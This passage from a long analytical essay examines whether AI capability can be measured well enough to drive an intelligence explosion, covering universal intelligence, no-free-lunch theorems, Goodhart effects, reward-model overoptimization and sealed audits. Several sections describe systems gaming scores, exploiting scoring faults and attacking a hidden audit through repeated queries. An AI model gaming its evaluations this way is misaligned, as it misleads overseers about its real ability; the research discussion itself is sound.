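Anyone who picks fixed weights can rank all systems, and the ranking will never be circular, as it was with EURISKO's fleets. Yampolskiy's objection is therefore strong against the claim that a change is an improvement in general, but weaker against the claim that a loop can keep improving by a chosen standard.

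His own suggestion was to approximate intelligence with IQ tests adapted to machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern in a single statistical factor, *g*. If machines showed the same pattern, the choice of weights would matter little, because a system that was ahead in one environment would usually be ahead in the rest. But Legg and Hutter (2007) had already explained in *Universal Intelligence* why we can't assume that they would. Using an IQ test assumes that the test-taker has abilities beyond special tricks for answering IQ questions. That is safe to assume of a human, or even an ape, but programmers can build a machine that has only those tricks. It might get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else.

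### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent and favor no species or culture. They started by informally defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, and an environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The rules of the game determine the reward, so each environment comes with its own goal.

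The formal measure is a weighted sum, like the totals for A and B, but over infinitely many environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
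- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity cuts the weight in half.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher.

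Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. On this view, an agent is intelligent if it does what is *likely* to succeed, even if it happens to fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers you one $10 note after another and, unknown to you, will shoot you if you accept the thirteenth. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed that saying "yes" brings money may refuse that note and survive. Selecting successors by their results is risky for the same reason, since a single good result may be luck.

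Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. If one could, it could be used to write a short program that goes through all strings of 0s and 1s in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, but by the definition of K, no program that short can print the string, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string shows that the string is simple, but in general one cannot be sure that no shorter program exists.

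Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, described the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations approach it but never establish its exact value. They looked for a practical approximation and believed that, without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers trying to build generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes complexity computable, which is one way to get a workable test. The C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, used this approach with letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j", and people who took it got intuitively reasonable scores. But it tests only the ability to find patterns, and Legg and Hutter objected that success in the world requires more than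 being "an insightful spectator".

Even the exact score would be a poor way to track an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Two advanced systems that both did nearly perfectly in the simple environments would therefore have almost the same score, even if one were much better at running a research laboratory, which would take far more than 100 bits to describe.

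The score also has a ceiling below 1. On one natural version of the scale, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, so no agent can score even twice as high. But Chalmers's argument has a capacity growing in proportion without limit, so universal intelligence could not serve as that capacity unless someone first stretched the scale, much as one can convert Elo ratings into odds. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, discusses what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

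### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If a language had a single short command for the whole game of chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments in that language, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. In the theory, a reference machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program, takes the place of the language.

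Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine did little harm, because K, the measure of complexity, is nearly independent of it. If a translator lets one machine run programs written for another, switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so even a short translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

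Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the highest reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on this environment. Every agent that happens to begin with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments.

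Leike and Hutter also considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Hutter had defined it in 2000, and its equations later led him and Legg to their measure of universal intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more credence to simple ones and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the top score when it uses the same reference machine as the test, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when the machines differ. Under some reference machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They concluded that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

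This result is surprising because the choice of machine matters much less for prediction. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence sees that digit whether its guess was right or wrong, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that any departure from its routine leads to hell, it will stick to the routine as long as the routine is tolerable, and never discover its mistake.

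Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, but failed because the required average does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that need just a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard. Even a machine rigged to make one environment count a thousand times as much as everything else needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

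Dropping the weights does not help either. Under this approach, one agent is better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another in this sense across the set of all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other from the first point at which they differ. The agent that scored 0.95 and 0.85 beat A and B outright only because the example had just two environments.

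There are many scales for general intelligence, and there is no mathematical basis for singling one out. This theory therefore cannot meet the version of the scale requirement that demands a uniquely correct number. But the rankings that Leike and Hutter overturn depend on bizarre environments, and someone who chose weights to reflect the tasks that occur in the world would get much more sensible results. Those weights would rest on knowledge about the world, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to do without.

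### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Critics often cite the no-free-lunch theorems against the idea of general intelligence. Wolpert, who proved the first of them, summarizes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He says that if all possible problems are equally likely, all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average, when performance is measured on cases the method has not yet seen.

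When every string of digits is equally likely, the digits seen so far carry no information about the next one. For example, there are eight three-digit strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose that all eight are equally likely and that the first two digits are 1 and 1. One rule predicts that the pattern will continue with another 1, and a contrary rule predicts 0. Only 111 and 110 begin this way, so each rule is right in one case out of two.

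Wolpert uses the equal weighting to prove things about other weightings, not to describe real problems. He finds that how well a method does overall depends on how well it matches the problems it will meet. To calculate this, one multiplies the method's performance on each problem by the probability of that problem and adds up the results, as was done for A and B. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set contains every scrambled version of each problem, with the same values at different places. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Randomly shuffling the altitudes on a map of Switzerland, for example, would not produce a map of another country, because real ground seldom jumps from a valley floor to a summit in one step.

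Legg and Hutter answered the critics that their measure does not treat all environments as equally likely, so the theorems do not apply to it. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes how to weight the environments. Wolpert says similar attempts to escape his theorems simply assume a particular distribution of problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to define intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for Legg and Hutter's weights.

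Scientists commonly choose among learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each on data held back from its training and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert compares this with keeping the method that makes the *most* errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the two approaches do equally well. A developer or self-improving AI that keeps the successor with the better results on unseen problems is therefore relying on an assumption that logic alone cannot justify.

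But science relies on the same assumption whenever people trust a theory because it correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Wolpert notes that researchers argue about almost every other assumption in machine learning but not this one. If the theorems showed that an AI cannot select better successors, they would also show that people cannot select better theories, and people evidently can. The theorems do rule out a system that is better at every conceivable problem, but an intelligence explosion would not require one.

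### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. All the intelligent systems we know are specialized, he wrote, and "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human". A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances. On this view, an AI cannot become arbitrarily intelligent by improving its "brain" alone, because its body, its environment and the surrounding culture would have to develop with it.

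Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. His main answer to the no-free-lunch argument is that we live in a world with regularities and need not care how a mind would do in a world without them. He illustrates this with methods for predicting the tosses of a possibly biased coin. The narrowest method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A more general one, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no opinion and learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability of heads at

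(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If a coin comes up heads 146 times in 200 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 147/202, or about 0.73, matching the narrow method by then. If another coin comes up heads only 14 times in 200, Laplace's rule gives 0.07 while the narrow method still gives 0.73. A human is more general still. If the tosses run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails and so on, Laplace's rule settles near a one-in-three chance of heads, but a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky puts an ideal predictor at the top of this ordering. It can learn any pattern a short program could produce, though no ordinary computer could run it. He argued that human brains can likewise handle a much broader range of problems than octopus brains, which is why people have been able to visit the Moon and octopuses have not.

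Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than Chollet's. Chollet's theorem rules out generality over all possible problems, but his conclusion was about the problems of the actual world, where the gap between humans and other animals shows that large differences in generality are possible. Yudkowsky also replies that human geniuses are weak evidence about AI, because all humans have brains of about the same size and design. The same objection applies to *g*, since a correlation between abilities within one species may not hold among machines with different designs.

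But Yudkowsky claims only that we can see "an informal ordering" for "large enough milestones". Even here, Laplace's rule, the more general method, does slightly worse than the narrow method when the coin really has a 0.73 chance of heads. It loses very little in that environment and gains a great deal in others, as did the agent that scored 0.88 and 0.85, so it will rank higher under almost any weights. A self-improving AI would often face closer choices. If a new version is 2% better at programming and 1% worse at planning, the informal ordering does not help, and somebody has to decide how much each skill matters.

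Chollet's other argument, that a mind needs a suitable environment to develop, concerns speed more than measurement. Yudkowsky agreed that some experience is always necessary, but asked why gaining it should take an AI decades when it might take days. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had recently taught itself in three days to play Go better than any human. Go is a favorable case, however, because the rules determine the winner and the program can play millions of games against itself.

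### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes defining and measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how effectively a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge into the system or by giving it enormous amounts of practice.

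Suppose that two programs reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after a million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. That measure also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from anything the system has met before. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow expressed a similar idea long ago when he defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. Their own measure also rewards fast learning, because slow learners miss out on rewards while they learn, but it does not subtract what the agent knew at the start.

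Chollet accepted that one can measure intelligence only relative to some range of tasks, which still leaves a choice of weights, and he chose tasks that humans can do. With the paper he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees a few colored grids turned into other grids and must work out the rule. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and can be counted. This makes the comparison between humans and machines fairer, but a tester must still find out how much relevant knowledge a system already has, which is hard if it was trained on much of the internet.

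Chollet's measure of intelligence, which rates how efficiently a system learns new skills, is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than a test of existing skill, because an efficient learner is more likely to cope with research problems nobody has solved before. But AI systems could also drive repeated self-improvement with skill gained through extensive training. An AI that needed a billion practice problems to become an excellent AI researcher would score low on Chollet's measure and could still design a better successor.

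### A capacity that amplifies itself

This suggests that a measure of general intelligence may be unnecessary. Chalmers had already restated his argument in terms of a capacity G that amplifies itself and correlates with some other capacity H that people care about. The obvious candidate for G is ability at AI research. If a new version is better at AI research and worse at writing poetry, the loop continues even if no one can answer Yampolskiy's question of whether the version has improved in general.

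The same difficulty arises within AI research, since one system may be better at writing code for experiments and another at deciding which experiments to run. But here the right weights depend on how research works, whereas nothing in mathematics makes one reference machine the right one. Suppose the two environments in the earlier example stand for these two skills, and that progress depends on both, so that one should multiply the scores instead of adding them. Agent A then gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and B gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In principle, one could find out whether multiplying is right by letting each agent build a successor and comparing the results, but that would be slow and expensive, and one would still need a way to compare the successors.

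The loop can run without the correlation between G and H, but the conclusion would then cover only AI research. An AI might become enormously better at designing AIs that are good at designing AIs, but hardly better at medicine or strategy. Whether present gains carry over from one domain to another is an empirical question.

Chalmers needs to assume that H becomes very large when G does, which is a stronger assumption than that H rises whenever G does. Suppose that every tenfold increase in G adds one point to H. After ten doublings, G is 1,024 times as large as at the start, but H has gained only about three points, even though the two always rise together. A correlation observed among today's systems is also weak evidence about systems far beyond them, especially if developers have selected hard for G in the meantime and Goodhart's law has begun to apply.

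Chalmers's restatement shows that the loop itself doesn't require a single scale of general intelligence, because people can build a better AI researcher without first agreeing on what general intelligence is. It leaves open whether the gains continue, and Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions applies equally to growth in G.

### Alexander's ordinals

Samuel Alexander, who proved the result about machines that rank above their creations, used a different kind of scale in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). He measures an agent by what it knows instead of what it does, and he uses ordinals instead of ordinary numbers. An ordinal marks a position in a sequence, and the ordinals continue past all the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2.

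Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1. In general, a program whose outputs all stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. To get much further, one has to notice the pattern in the programs written so far and write one for an ordinal larger than any the pattern would reach. Alexander conjectured that each such step requires more intelligence than the last. He defined an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program.

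He argued against using ordinary numbers with the example of an agent that spends eternity designing better and better agents but deliberately keeps each of them less intelligent than itself. If each new agent scored at least one point more than the last on an ordinary scale, one would eventually overtake the designer because of how ordinary numbers work, not because of anything about intelligence. On the ordinal scale, the series can go on forever below the designer, just as 0, 1, 2 and so on all remain below ω.

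Alexander's theorem concerns a designer that knows its creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful. The designer can use the code to write a program that prints every program the creation knows to stand for an ordinal. Because the creation is truthful, the designer knows that all of these programs do stand for ordinals, and therefore that the new program stands for an ordinal larger than all of them. The designer thus knows a larger ordinal than any the creation knows, so the designer scores higher.

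If each machine in a chain knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, the scores fall with every generation. A falling sequence of ordinals always ends. Even from ω, the first step down leads to some whole number, and from there only finitely many steps remain. So such a chain cannot be endless, even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is at least not a foregone conclusion. But the theorem does not by itself rule out a very long chain, and a million generations would be more than enough for an explosion in Good's sense if capability in the ordinary sense were rising.

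Like the Löbian obstacle, the theorem concerns designers that are certain about what they build. It does not apply to a system that developers produce by trial and error. A company that trains a language model has a file containing all of the model's internal numbers, so in a sense it knows the code. But it does not know that all of the model's statements are true, and with present models it knows that some are false. Similarly, an AI that trained fifty candidate successors and kept the one with the best test results would have evidence that the successor was usually right, which is not enough for the proof. Alexander pointed out another exception. If two designers each write part of a successor and keep their part secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, and the successor may score higher than both.

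The agents in the theorem are also highly idealized. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have unlimited time to list it, cut off from the world. An agent that thinks a million times faster than another therefore gets the same score if both would eventually reach the same conclusions. In Good's argument, speed matters a great deal. A designer might in principle work out everything its faster successor would ever assert, but need a thousand years to reach what the successor had concluded in nine hours.

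## How accurate the measurement must be, and how long it takes

Unlike Alexander's designers, who have all eternity, a real developer has a few weeks, a limited supply of test questions and several candidate successors, and adopts whichever candidate scores best. The scores will inevitably be somewhat wrong. An intelligence explosion depends on how wrong they can be before successors stop improving, and on how long it takes to make them more accurate.

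Early theorists treated evaluation as yes or no, since a Gödel machine either finds a proof or does not. From about 2018, research on proxies treated it as a matter of degree. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant defined a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They argued that the importance of these effects depends on how hard someone optimizes the proxy. A test that is accurate enough for choosing among ten candidates may therefore be useless for choosing among ten million.

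### What a noisy test is worth

Plant breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how much the selected parents exceed the average plant, and R is how much their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation among plants that parents pass on. If the selected plants give 10 grams more grain than average and h² is 0.3, the next crop gives 3 grams more than average. The other 7 grams of the parents' advantage came from better soil and luck.

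By analogy, the same reasoning applies to choosing among AI systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has ten candidate successors. Their true effects on ability average zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 point. The test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add up, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Only a fifth of this variance reflects real differences, and that fifth corresponds to h².

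The standard deviation of the scores is √5, or 2.24. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Therefore

apparent gain = 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.44 points,

true gain = 3.44 × 1/5 = 0.69 points.

Selecting with a perfect test would have gained 1.54 points, so a test with errors twice as large as the differences it is meant to detect still captures 45% of the available improvement. In nearly a quarter of rounds, the winner is worse than the system it replaces. Ten rounds still gain about 6.9 points on average if the supply of candidates holds up, which is enough to meet the selection requirement. However, a developer who added up the measured winning margins would believe the gain was 34 points.

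Statisticians call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines it with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse" and argues that even weak optimization of a measure makes a miss more likely. The forecast is more likely to miss, but the choice can still be a good one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone and recommends Bayesian statistics as the remedy. Here a Bayesian would multiply each of the ten scores by a fifth. This corrects the developer's beliefs about the winner, but the same candidate still wins because all the scores shrink in the same proportion.

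The correction does change the decision if candidates are usually harmful. Suppose the average candidate lowers ability by 1 point. On average, the top scorer will then appear 2.44 points better than the present system but actually be 0.31 points worse. A developer who adopts the top scorer every time will keep recording improvements while the system gets worse. Knowing how harmful the average candidate is, a developer will instead keep the present system unless a candidate scores more than 4 points higher.

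Developers can gain more from selection by testing more candidates or by testing each one more accurately. In the original example, raising the number of candidates from ten to a hundred increases the true gain from 0.69 to 1.12 points. Keeping ten candidates and halving the error increases it nearly as much, to 1.09 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions per candidate, because random error falls with the square root of the number of questions. That is still only 40% as many questions in total as giving a hundred candidates the original test, and developers don't have to build ninety more candidates.

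### The price of a fine comparison

Part of the error in a benchmark score comes from the limited number of questions. Suppose one system answers 50% of all possible questions of some kind correctly and its successor answers 51%. By the usual conventions, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). If each system gets its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per system is

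n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200.

The first bracket comes from the two conventions. The second is the sum of the two systems' variances on a single right-or-wrong answer, and 0.01 is the difference in accuracy. Because the formula squares this difference, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9,800 questions, while detecting an improvement of a tenth of a point takes almost 4 million.

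The comparison needs far fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones, because a successor usually succeeds and fails where its predecessor did. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, they disagree on only about 5 questions in 100, with the better system right on 3 of them and the worse one right on 2. About 3,900 shared questions are then enough. That is a small number if a computer can pose and mark each question in a few seconds, but if each is a task that takes an expert sixteen hours, having people solve the whole set once would take about thirty years of full-time work.

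These figures apply to the comparison requirement, which calls for a reliable verdict. Selection can work with much less reliability. The better system would score higher about 84% of the time on 500 shared questions and about 62% of the time on 500 separate questions. Those odds are too low for a company that must assure its customers that every new version is better, but a loop of many rounds could work with them.

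All of this assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the work that matters. Asking more questions reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong skill. For example, 39,200 questions about short programs would measure only skill at short programs, though very precisely.

### When harder selection stops helping

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant described four ways a proxy can fail, which Garrabrant had proposed in an earlier post. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for an imperfect score also selects for luck, as in the example of the ten candidates. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds, as with the breeder's large, watery seeds.

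In causal Goodhart, people break the connection between a measure and the goal by acting to raise the measure. For example, a company might train its model on practice problems in the style of a benchmark, which raises the score without improving the skill that used to produce high scores. Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. When the French colonial government of Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. EURISKO's rule H59 had no goals of its own, but it collected credit in much the same way.

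With normally distributed errors, the regressional effect reduces the gain but does not turn it into a loss. Extremal Goodhart can cause a loss, and *Embedded Agency* says the change in behavior may come with little or no warning because it lies outside the range of past experience.

The best-known experiment on the subject concerns reward models, which companies use to train language models. A reward model learns from human judgements to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers then train the language model to get high predicted ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that they had a true score to compare with the predictions. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold-standard model's ratings. They then optimized language models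 against the proxy using either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward answers that earn more reward, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score leveled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For training of this kind with reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the earlier formula for the gold score as

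R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting point at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. Training that far erases the whole true gain, although the proxy score still shows progress.

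A developer who can estimate the constants of such a smooth curve can stop optimizing near its peak. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues found that larger language models over-optimized by about the same amount as smaller ones. But in their setup, a common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving too far from the original, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers thought that some of the regressional part of the effect could be cleanly separated out but that the rest was "a bit blurry".

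The 2024 study found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

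All these experiments used a gold model or GPT-4 as a stand-in for the truth, and their curves are only as meaningful as that stand-in. In ordinary training, the developer sees only the proxy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern as a run that looks healthy because the training reward keeps rising, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. The developer needs those other evaluations to notice the decline.

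### Rare, enormous errors

Whether strong selection eventually backfires depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose that, in the example with the ten candidates, one candidate in a thousand happens to exploit a fault in the scoring program. The exploit adds at least 50 points to the candidate's score, and the exact amount varies enormously and is unrelated to how good the candidate is.

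| Candidates tested | True gain with ordinary errors | True gain with rare exploits as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

A developer who tests ten candidates will rarely encounter the fault in the measurement, but one who tests ten thousand will almost certainly pick a candidate that exploits it. That candidate will show the largest measured gain, even though on average it is no better than one chosen at random.

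In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result about selecting candidates by an imperfect score. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, and consider only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, which they let rise without limit. The outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average for all candidates, because an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extreme error. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates that pass rises without limit.

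Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by having two openly available reward models rate tens of thousands of texts. Most of the ratings were close to a normal distribution, though one model's ratings of random text were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme ratings also found no ratings large enough to worry about. These results are mildly reassuring about the two models, but light-tailed ratings do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The favorable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. An ordinary benchmark has a maximum of 100%, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a candidate that gets full marks by cheating will still beat an honest one that scores 80%.

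In the table, the exploits don't affect real ability, so the gain drops only to zero. If a candidate had to sacrifice real ability to exploit the fault, the gain would drop below zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes the weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization of the measure is useless, and the strong form, where it does harm. They too found that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

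In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI. Developers therefore can't know the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, so they can't predict where optimization will start to do harm. The paper treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default and calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems. It includes automated AI research among its examples of how people might lose control.

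Maier and colleagues' premise about human preferences is hard to dispute, but we can't conclude that the tail is heavy just because we don't know its shape. Their argument is also weaker for the narrow abilities that might drive a loop. People can check whether a program runs faster after it is written, so they may notice that a proxy has failed even if they could not predict when. If Maier and colleagues are right, the loop could still continue without stalling, producing systems that are very capable at something nobody wanted.

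### Keeping the test out of reach

Since the trouble comes from repeatedly selecting on a test, a natural remedy is to hide part of the test from the system. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their scheme, developers fix a hidden test, the sealed audit, in advance. After each round, the system earns a reward equal to the fall in its error on the audit and loses reward if the error rises.

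Suppose the error goes from 10 to 8, up to 9 and then down to 6. The rewards are 2, −1 and 3, which add up to 4, exactly the difference between the first error and the last. Everything in between cancels, so a system cannot pile up reward by going in circles. A real audit contains a limited number of questions, and its estimate of a system's error may be off by some amount. If it is off by at most Δ for every system that the loop might reach, then

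apparent improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ,

with one Δ for the starting point and one for the end. The number of rounds makes no difference.

How large an audit this takes depends on how many systems the loop might reach. If a question can add at most 1 to the error and there are N possible systems, then with probability 1 − δ

Δ ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of questions. To be 95% sure that the record never overstates progress by more than one percentage point, one needs about 212,000 questions for a thousand possible systems and about 350,000 for a million. The audit grows slowly with the number of systems, but this is still a great many questions. And for a large neural network the number of systems that training could reach may be so vast that the bound guarantees nothing.

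The guarantee also fails if the developers break the scheme's rules. Mittal and Gupta tested several ways of breaking them on programs that learned to solve grid puzzles. When they counted improvements but not setbacks, a program that kept forgetting and relearning the same things accumulated a reward of about 1.4, although its true performance had declined slightly. When a program scored itself on data it had selected, it overstated its progress by a factor of about 40.

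In another experiment, closer to what happens with public benchmarks, an attacker submitted 8,000 queries to a 200-question audit and saw only the scores. In all twenty runs, the attacker raised its apparent improvement 3.24 units above the true figure, about twice the permitted 1.64. Either rounding the scores before release or releasing a score only once reduced the excess to zero. Even without these precautions, the attack failed against audits of 3,200 or more questions.

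The system must also be unable to alter the audit. Mittal and Gupta assume this, and Lenat was trying to achieve it with EURISKO's protected code. Mittal and Gupta also say that their guarantee does not show that the audit covers everything people care about. Their first theorem limits the total reward to the difference between the initial error and the lowest possible error, so a system that starts with 40% errors can gain at most 40 points. An intelligence explosion would soon use them up, and somebody would then have to write a harder audit and find a way to connect its results with those of the old one.

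### How much a minimum round length matters

Writing and running such tests adds to the generation time. A minimum generation time, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed, keeps capability from becoming infinite by any date, but it still leaves room for very fast growth. In one example from the paper's author, Toby Ord of Oxford University, the improvement is proportional to the square of the present capability. With a starting capability of 2 and time in years, a model with continuous feedback reaches infinity after six months. If the system instead adds the square of its capability once a year, the figures are

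2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million, 11 trillion.

Only finitely many rounds of improvement fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is always finite and the curve has no vertical asymptote. Growth in years four and five would still be fast enough to alarm people living through it.

Even rounds that keep getting shorter may not produce an asymptote. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If they last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about twenty months. Some real rounds could take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. But Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

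He considers it plausible that rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum length, while each still improves capability by a fixed percentage. Growth would then speed up for a while and settle into a fast exponential until it approached some ceiling. An argument against an asymptote therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Even a constant tenfold acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year, which he regards as dangerous.

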